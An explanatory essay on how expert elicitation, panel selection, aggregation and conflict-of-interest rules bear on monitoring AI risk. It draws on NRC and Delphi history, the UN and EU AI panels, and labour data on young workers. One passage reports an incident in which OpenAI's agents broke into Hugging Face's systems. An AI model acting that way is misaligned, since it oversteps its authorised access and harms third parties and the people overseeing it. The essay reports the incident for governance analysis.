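# Using expert judgment from many disciplines to monitor and govern AI risk

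## What expert testimony adds to AI risk monitoring

Expert testimony is a statement of fact, probability or professional opinion that a decision-maker relies on because of the speaker's expertise. It can come from court witnesses, legislative hearings, written panels or surveys. Governments, AI companies and international bodies now use it to judge the risks of general-purpose AI, which includes large language models and other models that can do many kinds of task. They ask economists about jobs, psychiatrists about distressed users, lawyers about liability and security specialists about attacks, usually because nobody has yet measured what they need to know.

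The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it prepared to judge whether a repository could contain nuclear waste for thousands of years. The NRC's guidance, *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), defined expert judgment as information that a technical expert gives within their own subject, "based on opinion, or on a belief based on reasoning". According to the guidance, such judgment combines scattered and often conflicting sources into one picture but creates no new knowledge. By this definition, even an eminent cardiologist's view of the labour market is not expert judgment.

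### Testimony, measurement and consultation

Tests of AI models, counts of incidents and economic statistics are measurements. Two competent people who take the same measurement should get about the same result, but two equally qualified experts may answer the same question very differently. Kotra and colleagues wanted regulators to keep expert judgment separate from measured data, and to use it only after seriously considering other methods and finding them impractical. They also admitted that the two are hard to separate completely, since scientists use judgment whenever they choose a test method or interpret a result. For example, an incident count depends on how someone defines an incident.

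Dalkey's RAND Corporation study *The Delphi Method* (1969) places claims on a scale according to how much evidence supports them. Knowledge has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation has little or none, and the wide middle is "opinion". Dalkey objected to the habit of dismissing everything short of knowledge as guesswork. Most expert testimony about AI risk is opinion in this sense, and a decision-maker who uses it should expect a fair share of it to be false.

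Stakeholder consultation has a different purpose from expert testimony. A patients' group or a trade union is heard because it speaks for people whom a decision will affect. The same person can contribute in both ways. A nurse may testify about how a ward uses an AI tool and then argue the union's case on staffing. The notes should record the two separately, because evidence can refute the nurse's account of the tool much more easily than the case on staffing.

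### Where measurement runs out

The probability of a rare harm can't be estimated reliably from past frequencies. If a kind of AI catastrophe had a 45% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in five years (0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05). Five years without one therefore rules out only probabilities above about 45% a year, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Even this weak result assumes that the probability stays the same from year to year, and AI changes too fast for that. In such cases, the best available information comes from people who have studied the phenomenon, according to *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on methods for nuclear safety.

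Test scores also don't measure risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define AI risk as the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity. A score on a hacking test measures neither. It is an input to a risk estimate, which also needs to cover who would attack, what they would target and how the attack would lead to harm. Similarly, medical exam scores don't measure what happens on a hospital ward, and coding scores don't measure what happens to programmers' wages.

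Experts can help to connect an AI model's test scores to real-world risk. In a 2025 study by Murray and colleagues, which Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe in *Scalable Delphi*, cybersecurity specialists looked at a task from a hacking benchmark and assumed that it was the hardest one a model could solve. They then estimated the probability that someone with access to that model would succeed in developing malware, compared with a baseline of 25% without AI. Repeating this for five tasks of increasing difficulty gave a rough conversion from test score to risk. Each answer was a conditional forecast, a probability estimated on the assumption that a stated scenario comes true. The resulting risk estimate depends on both the measured score and the experts' testimony about what it implies, so an error in either would make the estimate unreliable.

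Experts can also offer judgments before the evidence is clear. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that governments which wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. That is a good reason to consult experts early, but it does not justify ending data collection. In 1989, the NRC's staff complained that the Department of Energy's plan for studying the waste site at Yucca Mountain relied too heavily on experts as a substitute for data and analysis, and Kotra and colleagues repeated the warning seven years later. The same criticism applies to an AI company that convenes a panel when it could study its own usage records.

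### One concern, from signal to decision

Some people worry that chatbots worsen their users' mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users (700 per million) showed signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and about 0.15% (1,500 per million) showed explicit signs of suicidal intent, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). These figures show that people in distress use ChatGPT, but not whether it made anyone worse.

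A computer scientist can say how far to trust the count. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 of whom are real cases, it would correctly flag 630 and wrongly flag 9,993, so 94% of its alarms would be false. Estimating a rate as low as 0.07% requires a far lower rate of false alarms, or human reviewers who check the flagged conversations.

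A clinician can judge whether a flagged conversation looks like illness and what a good reply would be, and can explain how a chatbot that agrees with a delusion might entrench it. Estimating how often this happens is harder because it requires a comparison with similar people who do not use the chatbot. An economist would ask whether users would otherwise have seen a therapist, called a friend, or gone without help. If many would have gone without, a strict limit on such conversations does harm that clinicians don't see. A lawyer would ask whether the company has to warn users, whether it may alert a relative, and what evidence of causation a court would accept. None of these experts can determine from their expertise alone whether the product is safe enough to stay on sale, because that also depends on how much harm people will accept for how much benefit.

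OpenAI acted before it published those estimates. In early September 2025 it had begun sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that reason for longer, and it said that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 mental health experts had helped, and replies that did not meet the company's standards for behaviour fell by 65 to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

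Other figures for the same update differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of test replies that followed the rules rose from 27 to 92% for psychosis and from 77 to 91% for suicide. Failures therefore fell by 89% and 61%, both outside the range of 65 to 80%. The Star reports a reduction of 39 to 52%, based on expert evaluations and compared with the older model GPT-4o. These numbers evidently come from different counts, so a regulator would need to check what each one compares before quoting it. All of them measure how closely the model kept to replies that OpenAI, with its clinicians' help, considered right. Finding out whether users fared better would require data about users.

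### Elicitation, aggregation and calibration

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting experts' judgments, usually as probabilities with reasons. Kotra and colleagues give the example of a rock layer sampled by only a few boreholes. Each expert studies the samples and gives a range of values for how easily water passes through the whole layer, with a probability for each part of the range. Specialists in probability train the experts beforehand, and a generalist who knows how the numbers will be used makes sure the questions suit that use.

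Aggregation combines several experts' judgments into one number, distribution or verdict. If three experts put a risk at 1%, 5% and 30%, their average is 12% and their median is 5%, so the organisers' choice between them would decide the outcome of a policy with a 10% threshold. In the 1980s, two American teams estimated earthquake hazard for nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, one at 69 sites and the other at 56 of those sites. They used essentially the same data but reached significantly different results. Kotra and colleagues report that a later review traced the differences mainly to how each team had aggregated its experts' answers.

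Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of 50 separate events a 10% chance, about five should happen. To be useful, a forecaster must also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gives every event the long-run average probability can be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone anything new.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a verified record of highly accurate forecasts. The term comes from tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran in the 2010s. Superforecasters may know little about psychiatry or computer security, but they bring to a panel a habit of giving numerical estimates and a record that others can check, which most specialists lack.

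### From bombing targets to AI

Formal elicitation has military origins. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four were economists, and the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after further questionnaires the range narrowed to 167 to 360 (heise online, *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*). The work stayed secret for about ten years before *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presented the procedure as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group. The Delphi method consists of repeated anonymous rounds in which experts see the group's answers and reasons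 and may revise their own.

The experts' disagreement had shrunk from a hundredfold to twofold, but nobody could tell whether their estimates had moved closer to the truth or only closer to each other. Dalkey later tested this with about 350 almanac questions whose answers were known. Fourteen groups of students gave about 13,000 answers. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimate more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. However, students guessing at almanac facts are very different from experts judging unprecedented events. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

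The nuclear industry supplied the other model. In 1975 the NRC completed its first study of the probability and consequences of severe reactor accidents. Critics objected, and *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* notes that the study lacked a comprehensive analysis of its own uncertainty. Its successor, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants and appeared in final form in 1990. There was little or no operating experience to help answer many of its questions, such as whether heat would rupture a steam generator tube before the molten core broke through the reactor vessel.

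In the first attempt to fill these gaps, the organisers relied mainly on in-house experts and project staff, and peer reviewers attacked the result. For the second attempt, they recruited from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, trained the experts to state probabilities, helped them break hard questions into parts, interviewed them one at a time and documented the answers. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*, which evidently describes the same study, reports about 40 experts and roughly 1,000 probability distributions, or about 25 per expert. Lorenz and Fritz put the number at several hundred experts. The lower figure fits the surviving records better. In *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, Harper, Breeding and colleagues name nine members of the panel on events inside the reactor vessel and list the questions for four other panels.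 Independence is also hard to achieve. The organisers meant to exclude anyone with a stake in the findings, yet the nine included an engineer from the reactor maker Westinghouse and a member of the NRC's staff.

Reviewers responded much better to the second round. They approved of the procedure, but nobody could check most of the estimates against actual events because severe accidents are too rare.

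Researchers have since applied these methods to AI, as in the malware study by Murray and colleagues. However, a three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months, and new models may be released in that time. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tried using language models as the panellists. They asked panels built on two leading models to estimate known but hidden success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and the estimates had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.98 with the true values. This is strong evidence that such panels can estimate benchmark scores. For quantities that nobody can observe, such as an attacker's real chance of success, Lorenz and Fritz could only test whether the AI panels agreed with human ones, which they did on most questions.

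Expert testimony now reaches AI governance by many routes. Companies recruit clinicians and security specialists to advise on their models and help test them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to model systemic risks, which under the EU AI Act are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. Touzet and colleagues list structured elicitation as one of the tools for this modeling. The EU's Scientific Panel advises the Act's enforcers, the UN has its own panel, and the International AI Safety Report brings together scientists from many countries to review the evidence. Judges and legislators hear experts in person, and research groups run surveys and elicitations that any of these bodies may use.

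Whichever method they use, the organisers work in much the same order: they choose a panel, write questions that its members can answer, combine the answers and report where the experts disagree. The nine steps in NUREG-1150, from selecting issues to final documentation, cover most of this process. They do not include comparing the experts' answers with later events, or a rule for how to respond to the estimates. A body that monitors AI has to add both, because it will put similar questions to experts again within months and somebody will have to act on the answers.

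## Choosing the experts: fields, numbers and independence

Choosing experts who can inform a particular decision takes longer than starting with a list of eminent people and finding questions for them, but it makes gaps in the panel much easier to see.

### From the decision to the fields

Suppose a health ministry must decide whether hospitals may let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, renew prescriptions without a doctor's signature. The ministry could allow this for all drugs or only for low-risk ones, or forbid it for now. The choice depends on how often the agent would make dangerous errors, so the ministry needs someone who tests AI models and a pharmacist who can say which errors are dangerous. It also depends on whether staff would notice the errors. Ward nurses know something about that, as do researchers who study how people supervise automated systems. A health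 economist can estimate what doctors would do with the time saved, and a lawyer can say who would be liable if the agent harmed a patient.

For each field, the organisers should then ask whether any plausible answer from an expert in it could change the decision. If the ministry has already promised to compensate every injured patient, liability may no longer matter, and the lawyer's seat could go to a second pharmacist. If nobody on the list knows how often nurses override the agent, the ministry will probably rely on a computer scientist's guess.

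A standing panel is harder to plan because its organisers do not know what questions it will face next year. They can appoint people from many fields at the start, or a smaller core group that can call in others.

### How a lay official can judge an expert

The people who choose individual experts usually can't assess their work directly. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals of competence, interests and biases, and track records.

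A biologist at an AI company might tell an official that the company's model would give a novice no real help in making a dangerous virus, while a biosecurity researcher at a university says that it would. The official can't follow the virology, but can notice whether each expert answers the other's objections. If the researcher points out that the company tested only people with laboratory training, and the biologist has no reply, the official has some reason to doubt the biologist's claim. However, quick and confident replies may only show skill in debate, and a careful scientist who admits to doubts can seem to have lost the argument.

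Agreement among experts is much weaker evidence if they got their opinions from each other. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to call the model dangerous if it is dangerous as if it is safe. If the official starts at even odds, ten independent experts who all call it dangerous raise the odds that it is to 1,024 to 1 (2 to the tenth power). If nine of them repeat what the tenth told them, the odds are only 2 to 1. Goldman made this point about a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The official should therefore also ask how each expert reached their view.

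Credentials may not cover the question an expert is asked. A doctorate in virology shows that a university once judged someone competent in virology, but no degree certifies the ability to estimate how much a chatbot helps a novice. Interests are hard to interpret too, because they give someone a motive for error without showing that they have made one. The biologist's salary is a reason for caution, but the researcher may depend on grants from a foundation that worries about this risk.

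Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because lay people can often check a prediction they could not have made. Nobody needs to know astronomy to see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. But nobody has a record of predicting pandemics that AI helped to cause. The researcher may have a record of predicting related things, such as how well the next year's models would do on biology tests, and the official then has to judge how far that skill applies to predicting pandemics.

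### What diversity does to an average

Picking the best individuals does not always produce the best panel, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the organisers average the estimates. For any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared difference between the estimates and their average. In the proof, each expert's error is the expert's difference from the group's average plus the average's difference from the truth. When one squares and averages these sums, the cross terms vanish because differences from an average always add up to zero. The social scientist Scott Page popularised the identity as the "diversity prediction theorem".

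Suppose an AI tool will cause 8 serious incidents next year, and three experts predict 2, 6 and 10. Their squared errors are 36, 4 and 4, which average 14.67. The variance of their estimates is 10.67, so the squared error of their average, 6, is 14.67 − 10.67 = 4. Three other experts nearly agree, predicting 2, 3 and 4, but their average is much further from the truth. Their squared errors average 25.67 and their variance is only 0.67, so the squared error of their average is 25.

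The identity holds for any numbers, so it can't prove that diverse panels are accurate. If someone who predicts 30 replaces the expert who predicted 10, the variance rises from 10.67 to 152.89. The average individual squared error rises by more, to 174.67, so the squared error of the group's average also rises, from 4 to 21.78. The identity also doesn't guarantee that the average will beat the best member. In the original panel, the experts who predicted 6 and 10 were each as close as the average was. It also concerns the spread of the estimates, not the variety of the experts' careers. A lawyer and an engineer who have read the same report may both predict 3, and only data can show whether people from different fields make different forecasts about AI.

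Shared errors also limit what organisers gain from a bigger panel. If *n* unbiased experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average estimate is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, 40 experts are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two. Five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 do better, as they are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones.

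Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim, often shortened to "diversity trumps ability", in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, each solver has a fixed method for improving on a proposed solution, and when one gets stuck, another takes over. The model assumes that no solver can always find the best answer alone, but that whenever one gets stuck short of it, someone else in the pool can make progress. Hong and Page proved that if the pool is large enough, a sufficiently large random group will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals. In a pool that large, the top performers are all copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places, while the random group includes someone who can make progress from each of them.

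The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that these assumptions nearly contain the conclusion, because they ensure that a group with every kind of solver succeeds and that many copies of one solver do no better than one. Thompson also attributed the random groups' success in Hong and Page's simulations to randomness rather than diversity, but the philosopher Daniel Singer later argued that diversity explained it. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues found that which group does better depends on the problem. When similar solutions had similar values, so that skill at one part of the problem carried over to others, groups of the best performers could beat random groups.

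Hong and Page's model doesn't fit expert panels on AI risk well. Its solvers can tell at each step whether a new solution is better than the last one, but a panel estimating the probability of a catastrophe gets no such feedback. The theorem is a reasonable argument against filling a panel with people who think almost alike, but it gives no reason to replace qualified people with unqualified ones.

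### Who sits on the UN and EU panels

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at 40 people, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain in an annual report, and in thematic briefs when they see a need. Their reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026.

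Judging by the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, 34 of the panel's 40 members are computer scientists, engineers or other technical and natural scientists. The other six are a journalist, a philosopher, a specialist in children's rights online, a specialist in AI governance, a former chief economist of the Singaporean investment fund GIC, and a trained physician who now works on AI in global health. None of the 40 has a legal job title, but Maria Ressa, the journalist and a co-chair of the panel, included lawyers when she listed the members' professions at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The short biographies may omit some relevant training, as Andrei Neznamov, the governance specialist, trained in law.

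The panel split into seven working groups, and members ranked them and chose the ones where they thought they could contribute most. One group covered economic implications, and most of its members must have come from other fields. Their own views on wages or jobs would not count as expert judgment under the NRC's definition. They could still summarise what economists have published, and summarising published research is the panel's main task. At a United Nations press conference in July 2026, Ressa said that the report drew on work by the International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank. But deciding which of several conflicting labour studies to trust takes an economist's training, and a single economist can't easily make those decisions for a whole report.

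The EU's Scientific Panel has 60 members and can alert the AI Act's enforcers to systemic risks. The European Commission describes the members as "leading technical experts" and lists areas such as capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. According to public profiles, at least three are legal scholars (Céline Castets-Renard, Michèle Finck and Maarten Herbosch), one is an economist (Jakub Growiec) and two are physicians who work on biosecurity (Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu). These six make up a tenth of the panel, but the share with training in these fields may be higher, since other members may have training that isn't evident from their current jobs.

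The EU has good reason to want a mainly technical panel. Its members help decide which general-purpose models need extra scrutiny and how to test them, and a labour economist could contribute little to either decision. AI companies know far more about their models than regulators do, so regulators need people who can read a company's test report and notice what is missing. The Commission also gets input from industry, civil society and academia through a separate Advisory Forum. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) contains a similar plan for the UN, with an expert committee and separate advisory councils for industry and civil society.

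The drawback of a technical panel is that it may also decide what kind of problem it is looking at. The UN panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, was about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticized the panel for treating this mainly as a failure to align the model. They argued that it was a failure of corporate conduct that liability law could already address. The panel did discuss liability in the brief, but raised doubts about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover, all of which a tort lawyer could have helped with.

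Even so, nobody can tell from the brief whether the panel's make-up was responsible. Five more lawyers might also have considered the agents' behaviour the most important part of the incident. The two explanations are also compatible, because a company can be negligent by running a badly aligned model without adequate controls.

The United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific panels add social science, local knowledge and private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest. Avoiding these conflicts is difficult because the people who know most about AI companies often work for them.

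### Rules on conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest matter even when they don't affect anyone's judgment. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers study panels run by a global network of science academies, allegations of bias can undermine a report no matter how competent its panel is.

The EU excludes people with the most obvious conflicts of interest. Under the European Commission's (2025) call for experts, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one, whether when they apply or during their term. They must also declare any other interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family. *Article 68* of the EU AI Act makes these declarations public. Members must update them whenever their circumstances change, and the European Commission's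 AI Office can dismiss anyone who doesn't.

The ban on employment and contracts covers only current ties. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both sit on the panel, used to work at OpenAI. Former employees can be especially useful because they know from the inside how a company tests its models. Readers of a former employee's declaration should check whether it mentions shares in the company.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) doubted that any such system could work. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, it argued that the Commission will find it impossible to manage conflicts of interest because AI providers have spent years funding academics and think tanks. ICCL also warned that providers could overturn the Commission's decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a pharmaceuticals case as a precedent. This objection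 is serious, but excluding everyone whose university takes money from AI companies would probably rule out many of the leading departments. Publishing the size and purpose of each grant would at least let outsiders distinguish a small departmental donation from a researcher's main source of income.

American law relies more on balance. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to most outside committees that advise the US executive branch. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it performs. Neither the appointing authority nor any special interest may inappropriately influence its advice. An AI company's employee can therefore serve alongside people with other views. Members whom an agency appoints for their own expertise usually fall under criminal conflict-of-interest law, but the agency can grant a waiver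 if its need for their services outweighs the conflict. Members who represent an industry or another group are generally exempt because everyone knows whom they speak for.

The diversity identity implies that opposite biases on a balanced panel cancel only if they are about equally large, and organisers rarely know in advance whether they are. If the truth is 8, an industry representative who says 2 and a campaigner who says 14 average to 8. If the campaigner says 30 instead, the average is 16, but the panel still looks balanced. The Act also gives no test for when a committee is balanced enough, which makes the requirement hard to enforce in court.

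### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN relies mainly on disclosure. Candidates for its panel had to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The General Assembly required donors' contributions to be public but did not require the UN to publish what candidates and members disclose.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes negotiating over the panel for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone wanted to keep big technology companies at a distance. Because the governments could not agree on detailed principles, they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.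 In the equivalent bodies for climate and biodiversity, member states decide on those rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

Some governments objected to the choice of members. The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the 40 members had been chosen through an independent review, but two UN agencies and the UN's own digital technology office carried out that review.

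Criticism of the UN Scientific Panel on AI grew after it published its preliminary report in July 2026. The panel's donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe as a private fund rooted in technology-sector wealth. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they complained that the report gave no amounts or conditions for the donations and no declarations of individual members' interests. They said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They also disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and their publisher disclosed that it had received Omidyar money.

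Oweke pointed out that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. According to the members' biographies, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. None could sit on the EU's panel, because all four companies provide AI systems. The UN's approach gives its panel direct knowledge of how such companies work, but these members may have to assess their employers' or competitors' products.

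In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A donor with money in an AI company has a reason to care what the panel writes about that company. This motive does not show that any donor influenced the panel, and outsiders can't judge how likely such influence is without knowing the amounts and conditions of the donations.

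The UN says that panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. It also says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. Ressa was more candid, telling the General Assembly in June that the pull of governments and industry money "does not disappear because 40 experts sit around a table". Ressa said the panel had felt this pull and had "held the line".

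These replies deal fairly well with Tucker and colleagues' worry that governments might filter the AI panel's findings, as they can when they approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. The replies do much less to answer the questions about companies and donors, because disclosure to the UN does not let anyone else check for conflicts. The critics note that other bodies handle disclosure in several ways. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel has a standing committee review confidential forms. For the AI panel, Tucker and colleagues recommended publishing full declarations, creating a standing committee and setting rules for when members must step aside. The UN could publish the declarations quickly, since it already requires members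 to make them.

### Who never applies

Declarations cover only the people who apply. Suppose 1,000 researchers are qualified for a panel, and half of them think AI could well cause a catastrophe. If 30% of the worried researchers apply and only 10% of the others do, the pool contains 150 worried people and 50 others. Even a fair lottery among the applicants would then produce a panel in which about three-quarters of members were worried. The bias could just as easily run the other way, for example if the most worried researchers distrusted the organisers and stayed away.

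Both the UN and the EU recruited through open calls, so both face this problem. The workload may make it worse. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's other co-chair, told the General Assembly that most members had two or three meetings a week, which favours people whose employers will give them the time. The European Commission's rules establishing the EU panel provide for payment when the AI Office asks experts to carry out tasks, which should make it easier for people without such an employer to take part.

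Networks also affect who applies and who gets chosen. Five of the EU's 60 experts, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of a single centre at the University of Cambridge. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced the selection of three more. The EU allows at most three nationals of any one country, but nationality is a poor guide to whether experts learned their views from the same colleagues. Bengio sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN's and chairs the International AI Safety Report, so if all three reach the same conclusion, a government should not treat this as three independent confirmations.

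Oweke notes that industry pays for much AI research and favours commercial applications over the study of AI's effects on society. A panel that wants researchers who have studied those effects will therefore have fewer to choose from, however fair its selection process is.

Organisers can reduce these biases by listing the candidates themselves. For example, they could list everyone who has published at least two papers on a subject in the past five years, then invite people at random within each field. Unlike an open call, this shows who declined. If 20 of 100 invited economists accept, the organisers can compare their publications with those of the 80 who declined, and phone a few of the 80 to ask for their estimates. If those estimates differ a lot from the panel's, the organisers will know roughly how much the panel's answer depends on who agreed to join.

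## What economists can contribute

Governments and companies have long recorded employment, wages, output and wealth, which include many of the figures that would show AI changing people's livelihoods. An economist on a monitoring panel can choose which figures to watch, test whether AI caused a change in them, and explain why companies might use AI in ways that harm other people. Economists can also forecast AI's long-run effects, but nobody can yet check how accurate those forecasts are.

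### Economic indicators as risk monitors

Total employment figures can hide early signs of job losses in a small group of workers. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026, employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI was only 0.2% lower than a year earlier, but among workers aged 22 to 25 it was shrinking by 3.8% a year. Workers of that age make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a steep fall among them barely changes the total. Anyone can follow the gap on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which uses records from the payroll company ADP.

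Someone who tracked only wages could miss AI's early effects on work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found little difference in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, though base salaries exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid work. In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official earnings records. Many chatbot users said they saved time, and some had taken on new tasks. But two years after ChatGPT's release, the study could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2%. Surveys of AI use may therefore give an earlier signal than wages, although workers can overestimate how much time they save.

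Productivity can also lag, because companies spend years reorganising work around a new technology before output per hour rises. Economists need separate indicators for concentration, such as the share of national wealth that the richest tenth of households own, because average income can rise while most of the gain goes to a few people.

### A warning sign in young people's jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of their work a language model could help with, and followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees of firms that use ADP for payroll. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. This gap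 had been 15% in July 2025, and it widened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

Many things besides AI could have caused this, so the economists needed comparison groups, such as older workers in the same occupations. If the cause were a slump in demand for software, 45-year-old programmers should have suffered too, but employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed groups grew by about 10%. This comparison can't rule out a general hiring freeze, which would also hurt young people most because fewer of them already have jobs.

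Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other possible causes. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the gap at 17.8 points, and adjusting for remote work left it at 15.2. Adjusting for education cut it to 9.1. The education result is hard to interpret because exposed jobs mostly employ graduates. If the pandemic damaged students' education and made recent graduates less employable, the adjustment removes a decline that AI didn't cause. But if AI is replacing the book knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

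The timing is ambiguous too. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points lost could be a return to normal, but that wouldn't explain the other 17. The size of the gap also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. ADP's 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole American economy.

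Humlum and Vestergaard had data on which employers had adopted chatbots, which the American team lacked. They found a similar decline in early-career employment in several exposed Danish occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than about 0.33 percentage points in the share of early-career workers at those workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a national decline of about 0.6 points, or a little under a quarter.

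This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for most of the decline, but the comparison has weaknesses. Even at workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work, so the comparison group was not free of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also acknowledge that a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them soon, before adopting any itself. Their data end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since. In the United States, the fall was steepest in the states where people use the AI model Claude most, although those states differ from others in many ways.

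Follow-up studies have not settled the dispute. In *You're (not) Hired*, L. C. Tucker (2026) of the US Census Bureau used official records of employers and employees and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries and states fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Up to a quarter of the relative decline might be due to interest rate policy. Hiring fell almost immediately, which is puzzling if AI was the cause, because few employers can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months.

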